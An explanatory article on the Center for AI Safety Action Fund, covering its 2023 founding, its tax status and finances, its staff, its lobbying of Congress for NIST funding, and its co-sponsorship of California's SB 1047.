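# The Center for AI Safety Action Fund: its founding in 2023 and its first year

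## Why the Center for AI Safety set up a separate lobbying organisation

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is a nonprofit advocacy organisation in San Francisco that lobbies the US Congress and state legislatures for laws on artificial intelligence. It began in July 2023 as a companion to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research charity that the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks had founded the year before. In its first year the Action Fund lobbied in Washington and co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. In California, a co-sponsor is an outside group that formally backs a bill and campaigns for it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

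The two organisations have the same president and at first shared an office, but they are separate corporations under different tax rules. Those rules are the most likely reason there are two organisations.

### CAIS and the Statement on AI Risk

CAIS started in April 2022, after Hendrycks finished his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley. Its first tax return, republished on the website Intellispect, reported five employees, $6.66 million in income and only $816,760 in spending. Its work was academic. CAIS hosted a workshop on machine-learning safety at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, and a contest in detecting "trojans", harmful behaviours that someone has hidden in a model. It also launched a fellowship for philosophers. It described its mission as safety research, building up the field of safety researchers and promoting safety standards, and did not mention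 legislation.

The Center for AI Safety became widely known on 30 May 2023, when it published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It made news because of who signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) led with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, so the heads of three leading AI companies had endorsed a warning about the technology they were developing. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signatories, and TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*, a profile from later in 2023, reported more than 500.

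In *AISN #28* (2023), a newsletter reviewing the year, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote that the Statement had significantly affected the thinking of top leaders in the United States and Britain. The evidence it gave supports a more modest claim. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said his government was "looking very carefully at this". The White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, answered a question about the Statement with a general remark about mitigating AI's risks. The president of the European Commission quoted the Statement in full in her State of the Union address. This was remarkable attention for a charity barely a year old, but in CAIS's account none of the three promised a law.

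The Action Fund followed within about two months. The Statement's success may have prompted it, but the timing alone does not establish this, and CAIS did not give that explanation in either of its annual reviews from the period. Its review of 2023 does not mention the Action Fund, even under the heading of advocacy. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024) describes the Action Fund's campaigns but does not explain why they needed a separate corporation. There is also slight evidence against a simple causal link, because CAIS already included advocacy in its mission, alongside research and field-building, in its press release of 30 May, before anyone could know how the Statement would be received.

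CAIS was clearer about why it wanted laws. It wrote in the 2023 review that reducing AI's risks requires both research and regulation, pursued quickly and together, because neither is enough alone. Hendrycks told TIME that he thought competitive pressure between developers was the largest risk factor, and that he hoped governments or international institutions would address it. If competition is the main danger, one careful company cannot remove it, so reducing the risk also involves persuading legislators. This explains why CAIS would want to lobby, but not why it needed a separate organisation to do so.

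### What a charity may spend on lobbying

CAIS is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but it may not take part in election campaigns and may lobby only within limits. The Action Fund is a 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation. It also pays no income tax on donations, but it may lobby for its cause without a spending limit and may do some election work as long as that is not its main activity. Its donors get no charitable deduction.

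These rules define lobbying narrowly, as trying to influence legislation, including budget bills, either by approaching legislators (for example, asking a senator to vote for a bill) or by urging the public to do so. Publishing research and advising a government department on matters other than legislation normally fall outside the definition, so a charity can do them without limit. Much of what CAIS listed as advocacy in 2023 was work of this kind. It sent a proposed regulatory framework to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency that had asked for comments, and it advised the British government on the science track of its AI Safety Summit.

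A charity may still do some lobbying. By default, lobbying must form "no substantial part" of its activities, a standard that sets no numerical limit. Most charities can choose a numerical test instead by filing a short form with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. This test caps lobbying at a share of the charity's annual spending, and the share falls as the charity grows. The table applies the test to CAIS's spending in 2022, the last full year before the Action Fund existed, and to its spending of about $7.16 million in 2024.

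| Slice of annual spending | Rate | CAIS in 2022 ($816,760) | CAIS in 2024 (about $7.16 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $47,514 | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | none | $50,000 |
| Everything above $1.5 million | 5% | none | $283,000 |
| Lobbying ceiling | | $147,514 | about $508,000 |

A charity's ceiling reaches its maximum of $1 million when the charity spends $17 million. Only a quarter of the ceiling may be spent on urging the public to contact legislators, which for CAIS in 2024 would have been about $127,000. CAIS's published financial summaries do not show whether it chose this test, so the table gives the limits that would have applied if it had. The vaguer default test may have applied instead.

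The spending limit would hardly have mattered in 2023, when the Action Fund spent $139,139 in total, less than even the smaller ceiling. In 2024, according to Siviq, another site that republishes nonprofit returns, the Action Fund paid outside lobbyists $501,237, nearly the whole of the larger ceiling, not counting employees' time. If the limit was the reason for a separate corporation, then the founders were preparing for campaigns they had not yet begun. That seems plausible, because forming a 501(c)(4) takes months and some legal fees, and it is much better to have one before a bill is introduced than to start the paperwork in the middle of a session.

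### The founding record

The Action Fund's tax return gives July 2023 as its month of formation. Its IRS determination letter, which recognises the organisation's tax-exempt status, dates from September. InfluenceWatch's *Center for AI Safety (CAIS)*, a profile on a site that tracks advocacy groups and their funders, dates the letter 29 September, but the name of the IRS file it links to contains the date 6 September. The difference has no practical consequence. The organisation became operational in September, when it also hired its first director and registered to lobby Congress.

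CAIS itself appears to be a charity, although InfluenceWatch also called that status unclear. Its profile in Cause IQ's database of nonprofits, *Center for AI Safety*, lists it as a 501(c)(3) that can receive deductible gifts, with a 2022 return that reached the IRS in November 2023. The confusion may have arisen because CAIS's legal name spells out "Artificial Intelligence", so a search for the short form could miss it.

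Both organisations gave the same website and the same address, the tenth floor of 505 Montgomery Street in San Francisco, and they shared a president. They are close in practice, but the charity does not legally own the lobbying organisation. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* classes the Action Fund as independent, with no parent body.

In its review of 2024, CAIS wrote that it had launched the Action Fund that year, with a formal launch event in Washington in July. But the tax record shows that the Action Fund had raised money, hired staff and obtained its tax status by the end of 2023, so CAIS probably meant the public launch rather than the founding. CAIS's newsletter review of 2023 did not mention the Action Fund, although it already existed and could lobby.

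### The first tax return

US nonprofits report their income, spending, officers and pay each year on Form 990, which the public can inspect. The Action Fund's first one covers July to December 2023. According to Cause IQ, the IRS received it on 15 November 2024, about sixteen months after the organisation formed and several weeks after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Nobody could therefore have used it to examine the Action Fund's finances during the fight over the bill.

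According to the accounts reproduced by Intellispect, the Action Fund received $718,870, all of it in contributions, and spent $139,139. It said it was in its early stages and was working to obtain 501(c)(4) status, secure funding and start its programmes. Pay, payroll taxes and benefits for two employees came to $106,636, about three-quarters of its spending. The next largest item identified in the summary was legal fees, at $16,415. The Action Fund did not specify what the lawyers did, but incorporating and applying for tax exemption would account for a good part of such a bill, and CAIS had paid a similar $18,083 in its own first year. Travel cost only $894, although the organisation had business in both Washington and Sacramento.

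The Action Fund reported paying nothing to outside lobbying firms in 2023, but it could still have lobbied through its own staff. The costs of lobbying by employees are reported under salaries, and the Action Fund had an employee whose career was in Congress.

At the end of December 2023, the Action Fund had $579,731 left, four-fifths of what it had raised and more than four times what it had spent. It entered 2024, the year of SB 1047, with only $28,254 in liabilities.

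### Who paid for it

The tax record lists the $718,870 as a single sum and does not show who the donors were or how many gave. Nonprofits list their larger contributors on an attachment called Schedule B, but a 501(c)(4) does not have to make those names public. In Siviq's published data from the Action Fund's next return, the word "RESTRICTED" replaces every contributor's name, address and amount.

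CAIS could have given the Action Fund money in 2023, even though the Action Fund's accounts for that year report no contributions from "related organisations". The form's technical definition of "related" depends mostly on legal control, and in its 2024 return the Action Fund said it was not related to any other entity. If it took the same view a year earlier, it would have included a gift from CAIS in the general line with all other contributions. CAIS may also have provided help in kind, since the Action Fund recorded $98,798 of donated services and facilities in 2024, again without naming the giver.

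Much more is public about who funds CAIS. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a profile compiled from grantmakers' own returns, lists $13.0 million in grants across 2023 and 2024. The Good Ventures Foundation, the philanthropy of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave about $9.2 million of that in two general-support grants in 2023. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages charitable funds for individual donors, gave $1.46 million that year.

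All of this money went to the charity under its own tax number, so the donors cannot be assumed to have backed the Action Fund. CAIS could not simply have passed the money on, because a charity that gives unrestricted funds to a lobbying organisation may have to count them against its own lobbying limit. Politico later reported on the money behind the Action Fund, but the tax filings alone do not show who supplied the first $718,870.

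### Officers and staff

Hendrycks was president of the Action Fund from the start, working five hours a week without pay. His main job remained CAIS, which had paid him $119,465 for full-time work in 2022. He had also become safety adviser to xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk launched the month the Action Fund formed, so he was advising an AI developer while leading a group that lobbied for rules on AI developers. He told TIME that he held no equity in xAI and took a salary of $1 a year to avoid conflicts of interest. That addresses the financial conflict, but an adviser can have loyalties that don't depend on pay.

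Bri Treece, the secretary, did more of the unpaid work, at 15 hours a week. Treece was also chief operating officer of CAIS, according to Cause IQ. Kelsey Lawler was treasurer for five hours a week until December 2023, when Anthony Barrett took over at one hour a week. The Action Fund paid neither treasurer.

Varun Krovi, now the executive director, was the only full-time person named in the 2023 return. *Action Fund Team*, a page on his employer's own website, says he has more than 15 years of experience in policy and advocacy, including time as a chief of staff on Capitol Hill. It also says he played a key role in shaping the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chipmaking, and a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. His experience in Congress is more relevant to the Action Fund's purpose, because it meant the organisation's first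 senior hire knew how congressional offices work, whereas CAIS had hired for research.

The Action Fund stated in its 2024 return that it had hired Krovi in September 2023. He received $80,208 that year, about three and a half months' salary at his 2024 rate of $274,168, which suggests he started around the middle of September. The Action Fund added that he had been neither a director nor an officer when he negotiated the contract. This is relevant because federal law penalises nonprof​it insiders who receive excessive pay, but exempts fixed payments under a newcomer's first contract.

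It is less clear when Nathan Calvin, the senior policy counsel, joined. He held the post by 21 May 2024, when a press release from SB 1047's author quoted him under that title, according to InfluenceWatch. The Action Fund's 2024 return listed him as a full-time employee with $122,049 in base pay but gave no starting date. The 2023 return doesn't name him, but he could still have worked there that year, because the form requires names only for directors, officers and certain senior or highly paid staff. The Action Fund had a second, unnamed employee in 2023 and reported $16,982 in salaries beyond what it paid its leadership. That employee could have been Calvin in his first weeks or someone else.

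## Lobbying Congress, from September 2023 to mid-2024

The Action Fund's registration as a federal lobbying organisation took effect on 11 September 2023, around when Krovi started work. It registered as an employer of its own lobbyists, not as the client of an outside firm.

Once registered, an employer files a quarterly report that estimates what it spent on lobbying and lists the issues and bills, the chambers or agencies it contacted, and the employees who lobbied. It doesn't have to name the legislators it met, divide the money between bills or say which side it took. According to ProPublica, whose database republishes these filings, organisations round the amount to the nearest $10,000. Those with their own lobbyists can skip the report for any quarter in which they spent less than about $13,000, a threshold that rises with inflation. ProPublica also warns that some organisations wrongly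 include other spending, such as the cost of lobbying state governments.

Even a complete report can give little idea of what a lobbyist did during the quarter. In ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, Krovi said lobbyists like to offer lessons on the technology because "you are not asking them to support X bill or oppose Y bill". The lobbyist first gets to know the member and the staff. Craig Albright of the Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM, called this kind of education "the primary thing that we do". An organisation could spend a lot on such work and have few bills to report, so a short list of bills is poor evidence that it did little.

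### A similar name and a different organisation

The Action Fund is easy to confuse with the Center for AI Policy, a separate nonprofit that also began lobbying Congress about catastrophic AI risk in late 2023. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc* lists one lobbyist for the center, Jakub Kraus, and one bill, the AI Labeling Act of 2023, which Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii had introduced.

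The Center for AI Policy's own lobbying record is split between two listings. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy* lists different lobbyists from the other, including a former chief of staff to two House members. It is probably an outside firm's registration for the same group under a longer name. If so, the lobbying tracker Legis1 is wrong that the group used only its own employees. Legis1 puts the group's spending at $483,720 from December 2023 to early 2025.

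The two organisations had different plans. The Center for AI Policy described its mission as urging Congress, "directly and openly", to pass laws that would change developers' incentives. It worried most about bioweapons, runaway self-improvement by AI systems and a gradual loss of human control. It concentrated on Congress because it thought no other institution had enough power. The Action Fund worked on both state and federal policy from the start. Its clearest federal campaigns were for money to study and test AI, which is much easier to ask of a legislator than new duties for developers.

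### Close to $100,000 in one quarter

Politico reported in February 2024 that the two groups had each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of 2023. That figure looks high for the Action Fund, which spent only $139,139 in total between July and December and paid no outside lobbying firm.

But lobbying costs include the pay of employees who lobby, and federal law also counts the time they spend researching and preparing for meetings. At his 2024 rate, Krovi would have earned about $68,500 in the quarter. The Action Fund's other salaries came to $16,982 for the half-year, and payroll taxes and benefits added roughly $9,400. Even if all those smaller costs fell in the last quarter, the total would be about $95,000.

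Politico's figure is therefore possible, but only if the Action Fund counted nearly all its staff time as lobbying or added a share of its other costs. A reported figure of $90,000 would fit both Politico's description and the tax return. The accounting method could also matter. On the standard form, as in a report filed by another advocacy group, The Alliance for Secure AI Action (2026), an organisation can use either the lobbying law's definitions or one of two sets from the tax code. One of the tax definitions includes state lobbying and appeals to the public. If the Action Fund chose that one, some of the money may not have been spent on lobbying Congress.

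The Action Fund's spending then rose. The Longterm Wiki, an online database, lists $490,000 in lobbying spending for 2024. The wiki lists the wrong founding year, so its figure should be treated with some caution, but it is close to the $501,237 for outside lobbyists on the Action Fund's tax return for that year. The two figures may differ because the tax figure can include work in Sacramento and excludes employees' time. According to the wiki, the Action Fund also made 15 proposals to congressional offices for adding AI safety measures to defence and general funding bills, but the wiki does not show whether any became law.

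### Money for the AI Safety Institute

The most concrete federal achievement claimed for the Action Fund is $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, a new body for testing advanced AI within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Center for AI Safety wrote in its review of 2024 that the Action Fund had won this money by organising a bipartisan congressional letter, but did not identify the letter.

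The best match is a letter that a group of senators sent to the Senate Appropriations Committee at the start of 2024. They asked for $10 million for that fiscal year, according to the copy on the website of Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. NIST would use the money to hire experts in red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), set up a joint research centre and support a consortium of outside organisations. Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024) reported the request in January.

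Sources disagree about who sent it. The law firm Akin Gump, in *"Group of Four" Call on Appropriators to Fund AI Safety Institute* (2024), named the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, along with Todd Young, Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich. But Young's press release of 7 March, *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), lists Maria Cantwell instead of Schumer. Both lists include senators from both parties, which fits CAIS's description.

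The March release announced that the spending bill included the requested $10 million. Schumer's own announcement, published by Senate Democrats, gave the amount as "up to $10 million", so the full sum was not guaranteed. It also credited Schumer's call for action.

The Action Fund probably did real work on the letter. Organising such a letter usually means supplying a draft, finding senators to lead it and asking others to sign, and a former chief of staff like Krovi would know how to do all three. Senators don't normally name the lobbyists who helped, so a lack of public credit would prove little. CAIS's word "successfully" also implies that this work decided the outcome, but the evidence for that is much weaker, because the majority leader wanted the money too and $10 million is a small item in a federal spending bill.

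The second funding campaign is better documented. On 23 April 2024, more than 80 organisations asked the leaders of the House and Senate appropriations committees to meet NIST's $48 million request for AI-related work in the next fiscal year, and objected to recent cuts in the agency's budget. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) published the list of signatories and named five groups as leaders of the effort: itself, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Software Alliance, Public Knowledge and CAIS.

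CAIS later credited this letter to the Action Fund, although the Federation's announcement named the charity. The difference matters legally because a letter of this kind counts towards a charity's lobbying limit. The Action Fund most likely did the work under the charity's better-known name.

The signatories included Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM, but also the American Civil Liberties Union, the consumer group Public Citizen and the Center for AI Policy. Such a wide coalition was possible because they were asking for research, standards and testing, and proposed no new duties for companies. The letter is evidence that the Action Fund's circle could work with almost everyone on NIST's budget, but it provides little evidence about support for regulation.

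Groups can also influence policy by replying to government consultations, and the similar names can cause confusion here too. CAIS, the charity, replied to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration in 2023. The Center for AI Policy, the other group, replied when the same agency asked about AI models whose internal parameters anyone can download. Its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended better forecasting of dangerous capabilities and keeping the parameters of high-risk models from becoming widely available. Public comments of this kind are exempt from lobbying disclosure, so they would not appear in either group's quarterly reports.

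### The Washington launch

CAIS and the Action Fund held their formal launch on Capitol Hill in late July 2024, ten months after the Action Fund had registered to lobby there. Washington AI Network's *Center for AI Safety hosts DC launch event* (2024) dates it to 24 July but calls the day a Tuesday in one place and a Thursday in another. (24 July was a Wednesday.)

Krovi welcomed more than 100 guests, and Representative French Hill, an Arkansas Republican, gave the opening remarks. Pamela Brown of CNN then interviewed Schatz about how Congress should approach AI and moderated a panel with Hendrycks and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who sat on CAIS's board. The speakers from Congress came from both parties, but the four other sitting House members the Washington AI Network named as guests were all Democrats, and the three Senate chiefs of staff it named all worked for Democrats.

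This was good access for an organisation that had only a tiny staff a few months earlier. But attending a reception doesn't commit a legislator to anything, and by then the Action Fund's hardest legislative fight was in California.

### The dispute over motives

Politico's February article was mostly about whose interests this lobbying served. Critics of the lobbying argued that talk of extinction benefits the leading companies, because strict rules justified by an imagined catastrophe could raise barriers to entry that only large developers can overcome. They also argued that Congress would give less attention to existing harms, such as discrimination and lost jobs.

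The groups' funding made the suspicion more plausible. Politico connected the two groups to Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker financed by Moskovitz, and to Lightspeed Grants, which Tallinn backed. Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic. A donor can fear a technology and own part of a company that makes it, and outsiders have no good way to tell which motivated the donations. Politico also did not specify how much of the money went to the Action Fund and how much to the charity.

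Calvin replied to Politico that the risk from AI was still neglected and that AI development could outrun efforts to deal with it. This is a fair answer to the charge of distraction if one accepts that the risk is serious, but it does not address the charge about small companies. Calvin came closer to addressing that charge in a May 2024 statement on SB 1047, quoted by InfluenceWatch, calling for safety policies that would also keep AI accessible to "academic researchers and startups". Whether a law achieves that aim depends on which developers it covers.

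The complaint about barriers is weak when judged by the federal record up to mid-2024. Funding NIST imposes no costs on start-ups, and the April letter was signed by Hugging Face and EleutherAI, two organisations that help small developers use open models. The complaint applies better to the Center for AI Policy, which wanted developers of high-risk systems to need permits. The group replied that it sought narrow laws covering only the most advanced systems and chips.

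Some of the largest companies were fighting the rules, which also counts against the idea that extinction warnings serve "incumbents". Center for AI Safety's *Lobbying on AI Regulation*, a 2024 newsletter, cited later reporting by Politico that IBM, Meta and Nvidia, with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch, were spending tens of millions of dollars to block strict safety rules. CAIS had an obvious interest in repeating this, but the reporting was Politico's. The reporting is still consistent with a narrower version of the critics' argument, that licensing would help a few leading developers such as OpenAI at the expense of rivals, including large ones.

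As for distraction, two small nonprofits could hardly have crowded out everyone else lobbying on AI. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* found that corporations or trade groups aligned with them had hired 85% of the people who lobbied on AI in 2023. The technology industry had close to 700 lobbyists, a fifth of the total, which implies about 3,500 altogether. The number lobbying the White House on AI grew from 323 in the first quarter to 931 in the fourth. According to *AI Lobby Expands*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, more than 550 organisations lobbied the federal government on AI in the first half of 2024, up from 460 in all of 2023.

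The critics reasonably respond that counting lobbyists misses more important channels of influence. The Daily Beast pointed to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that had taken $25 million from Open Philanthropy and, by the Daily Beast's account, heavily shaped President Biden's executive order on AI. If that is right, people worried about extinction had considerable influence in Washington before the Action Fund had done much. But this argument is about think tanks and philanthropy, and the Action Fund's own lobbying adds little to it.

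By spring 2024 the extinction argument also seemed to be losing support in Congress. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican chair of the House AI Task Force, told Politico in April that licensing advanced AI would be "the wrong path". Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had once called himself "freaked out" by such systems, now wanted to know exactly what threat a law would stop.

In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by billionaires, including Moskovitz. Critics quoted in Politico had earlier suspected the movement of protecting the AI industry, not turning the public against it. Sacks and these critics objected to some of the same donors, but their accounts of what the money was for are hard to reconcile.

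### From societal-scale risks to US leadership

The Action Fund changed how it described its purpose. In 2023 it described itself, in text reproduced by Cause IQ, as promoting federal and state policies "that reduce societal-scale risks from artificial intelligence". CAIS used almost the same phrase for its own mission that year, and the phrase still appeared in the account of the launch in July 2024. On its 2026 website, the Action Fund says it aims to keep the United States ahead in AI and guard against "national security threats" from the technology.

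The change probably came between July 2024 and May 2025, since an archived copy of the site from that May already had the language about American leadership. Donald Trump won the presidency in between, and an advocacy group that wanted Republican votes had good reason to talk about national security. The election may not fully explain the change, because Politico had reported in 2024 that the companies opposing safety rules wanted lawmakers to worry about China instead, so the argument already had influence in Congress.

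The new priorities are partly different policies and partly old ones with a new justification. *Action Fund Policy Priorities* starts with federal money for American chip factories, easier permits and immigration for skilled workers, none of which makes an AI model safer in itself. It then calls for stricter enforcement of export controls, a registry of the most advanced chips and hardware that would disable a chip in an unauthorised country. But it also supports protection for whistleblowers, safeguards against misuse and reporting duties for providers of advanced models, all of which would have suited the 2023 mission. The page keeps some of the older language, referring to minimising AI's "global-scale risks", and the site appeals for donations to help reduce them.

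## From a 2023 outline to co-sponsoring California's SB 1047

While Krovi worked on Congress, the Action Fund's larger campaign developed in Sacramento around SB 1047, a bill that began as a legislator's own project. Its author, the California term for the legislator who carries a bill, was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Co-sponsors, such as the Action Fund, usually suggest wording, recruit other supporters and find witnesses for hearings, but they cannot vote on the bill or amend it. Calvin explained this in May 2024 on the Cognitive Revolution podcast's *Emergency Pod* episode, because in Congress a bill's "sponsor" is the legislator.

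### Wiener's outline of September 2023

Wiener seems to have become interested in AI through social gatherings. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill, cited a New York Times report that he had attended a series of "A.I. salons" in San Francisco in 2023, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology's future. Calvin also traced Wiener's interest to conversations in the city.

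In September 2023, Senator Scott Wiener announced SB 294 in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. It was an "intent bill", which states what a law should do without giving the full legal text. It was too late in the year for the bill to move through the normal process. Wiener wanted to put a proposal in print for people to criticise, refine it over the autumn, and return with a complete bill in January.

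SB 294 would have required companies building the most advanced models to disclose which dangers they tested for, how they would respond to warning signs, and when they would consider it too dangerous to give a model new capabilities. The outline also called for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and smaller developers, and "strong liability" for companies that failed to take precautions.

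Wiener's announcement named one organisation that his office had consulted, the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group founded by Paul Christiano. It did not mention CAIS or the Action Fund. Wiener said he had consulted many experts, so CAIS could have been among them, but there is no public evidence that it helped with the outline.

### When the Action Fund became involved

Almost everything public about the timing comes from Calvin, who described it three times in 2024. In May he told the Cognitive Revolution podcast that CAIS had set up the Action Fund partly because policymakers, including Wiener, were getting in touch and CAIS wanted an organisation that could do more direct policy work. He said Wiener had then published the outline and asked the Action Fund and the other co-sponsors to help fill it in. In August he gave the same order of events on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

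His July account, at least as published, is inconsistent about the order of events. Pirate Wires (2024), a technology publication, quoted him in an editor's note as saying that the Action Fund came into being after Wiener "approached us about being a co-sponsor". The same note gives a different order, in which Wiener contacted CAIS, CAIS set up the Action Fund, and Wiener then asked the Action Fund to co-sponsor.

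That second order fits the other evidence better. The Action Fund formed in July 2023, two months before the SB 294 outline, so if Wiener's first contact with CAIS helped prompt the new organisation, it must have come before the outline. The invitation to co-sponsor came later, between mid-September 2023 and 8 February 2024, when Wiener's office named the Action Fund as a co-sponsor. No published letter or meeting record gives a more exact date.

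Calvin also gave a reason for creating a separate corporation, which CAIS's annual reviews had not done. He overstated the law when he said charities can't do direct policy work, but a state senator's interest would explain why the founders prepared so early for larger campaigns. His account is still one employee's recollection from the year after the founding.

### How much of the text it shaped

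According to accounts from both sides of the fight, the Action Fund played a substantial part in drafting the bill. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that the co-sponsors had put "technical meat on the bones" of Wiener's intentions. Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous supporters of the bill, credited the three co-sponsors with "much of its specifics". Goldman (2024) reported in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* that Hendrycks himself had played "a big role in drafting" it.

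Pirate Wires went further, claiming that the Action Fund had effectively written the bill. Its main evidence was Calvin's May interview, which does not support so strong a claim. In it, Calvin said that the co-sponsors gave technical advice and suggested amendments, while Wiener and his legislative director made the final decisions. Calvin had reason to credit the senator, and the bill's opponents had reason to present it as a lobby group's work.

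The table shows what the drafting added by comparing Wiener's description of SB 294 with the version of SB 1047 dated 20 March 2024, as summarised in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

| Subject | SB 294, September 2023 | SB 1047, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Most advanced models, judged by computing power; no figure given | More than 10^26 operations in training, or similar performance |
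| Developers' main duty | Disclose plans for testing and for responding to danger | Assess the model before training, test it afterwards, add safeguards before release |
| Oversight | An unnamed reviewing body | A new Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology |
| Enforcement | "Strong liability", without details | Lawsuits by the Attorney General, with court orders and penalties |
| Cloud companies | Check customers' identities | Check identities, keep records for seven years, be able to shut down quickly |
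| CalCompute | Included | Included |

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already used 10^26 operations as a threshold for reporting to the government, and the bill's definition of a large computing cluster closely follows the order's wording. Calvin said the bill's main categories of risk also came from the order. The Action Fund therefore did not necessarily invent the bill's new technical details. Choosing and adapting the federal definitions took drafting work, but anyone in the group could have done it.

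CalCompute's origin is also uncertain. CalCompute was already in SB 294, and Wiener's office said at the time that it built on a Stanford proposal for a national research cloud. Astral Codex Ten, however, attributed the idea to the economic justice group among the co-sponsors and guessed that someone had made a deal to combine that group's wishes with those of the AI safety groups. Either the economic justice group was involved before the date Calvin gave, or the blog's sources were wrong about where the idea came from.

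The Action Fund probably had a large influence on the bill's text, but nobody outside the negotiations can measure it, because no public drafts from the autumn and winter show who proposed which clause.

### What SB 1047 would have required

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024 and announced it the next day. *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* described duties for developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Developers would have to test these models for safety before release and protect them with cybersecurity measures. Wiener's office estimated that such a model would cost over $100 million to train and would be substantially more powerful than any existing at the time.

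The March version required developers to decide, before training a model, whether they could reasonably rule out its having a "hazardous capability". This was defined as the ability to make certain disasters significantly easier to cause, such as mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered a model that did $500 million in damage by acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person, and other threats of similar severity.

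A developer that could rule these out had to certify this under penalty of perjury and was then exempt from most of the other duties. Before training began, a developer that could not rule them out had to secure the model, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety protocol. After training, it had to test the model and could not release it while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

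The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a developer or order it to delete a model. Penalties could reach 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. These remedies were available only after harm had occurred or when there was an imminent threat to public safety.

CalCompute, a proposed computing cluster, was much less definite. The Department of Technology would hire consultants to plan it, and the money would have to come from later state budgets, grants or donations.

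Wiener's office promised that the bill would create no new obligations for start-ups, but the March wording did not guarantee this because it also covered models that performed similarly to those above the threshold. As training became cheaper, a small company might have reached that performance for far less than $100 million. Critics therefore had a fair point about barriers to entry, which Wiener's later amendments largely addressed. By late August, according to 80,000 Hours, the bill covered only models that cost at least $100 million to train, or versions of those models that a developer had spent another $10 million modifying.

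Brice (2024) reported in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* that Wiener had also dropped the new regulator and replaced criminal penalties for lying to the government with civil ones. Anthropic had asked for several of the changes. Calvin thought the company had a fair point that California might struggle to fund and staff a specialist regulator, and added that the state's budget deficit was another reason to drop it.

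### What each co-sponsor stressed

The Action Fund's partners were Encode Justice, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive organisation concerned with economic power. In their February 2024 statements, they presented the bill quite differently.

In Wiener's announcement, Calvin said California should adopt the industry's best practices to avoid AI's "most severe risks" while keeping the technology open to researchers and start-ups. He did not mention extinction, the subject that had made CAIS famous eight months earlier. (The announcement also shows that Calvin was already the Action Fund's senior policy counsel by 8 February, three months before the press release that InfluenceWatch quoted.)

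Sneha Revanur, Encode Justice's founder, spoke about protecting "our generation and future generations" and welcomed young people's contribution to the bill. Safety was her main subject too, but she put more weight on cooperation between government, industry and communities.

Economic Security California Action hardly presented SB 1047 as a safety bill. The group's *Landmark CA legislation would create 'public cloud' allowing equitable AI access* (2024) opened with CalCompute and mentioned testing requirements only afterwards. Teri Olle, the group's director, complained that "a handful of corporate actors" dominated the AI market and argued that public computing power would let more people develop useful systems.

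These differences were politically useful. A legislator who found catastrophic risk far-fetched could still like the idea of breaking up a concentrated market, and the bill was harder to dismiss as the work of one movement. But the coalition had to defend a regulatory bill and a public infrastructure project at the same time.

### What the campaign year changed

The Action Fund's tax return for 2024, as republished by Siviq, shows revenue of $3,577,153, about five times the amount for its first half-year. Spending rose about seventeenfold, to $2,394,762. The Action Fund named only one bill, SB 1047, in the return's description of its programmes.

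It still had only four employees, and outside help absorbed most of the money.

| 2024 spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Outside lobbyists | $501,237 |
| Lawyers | $476,914 |
| Other outside services | $765,098 |
| Employees, including benefits and payroll taxes | $570,202 |
| Everything else | $81,311 |

Legal fees were 29 times those of 2023, and the Action Fund assigned nearly all of them to programmes, not administration. The obvious explanation is work on a complicated liability bill, but the return does not describe what the lawyers did. The largest item, other outside services, is even less clear. Advertising came to $164, so the Action Fund must have recorded the cost of any substantial publicity campaign it paid for under another heading.

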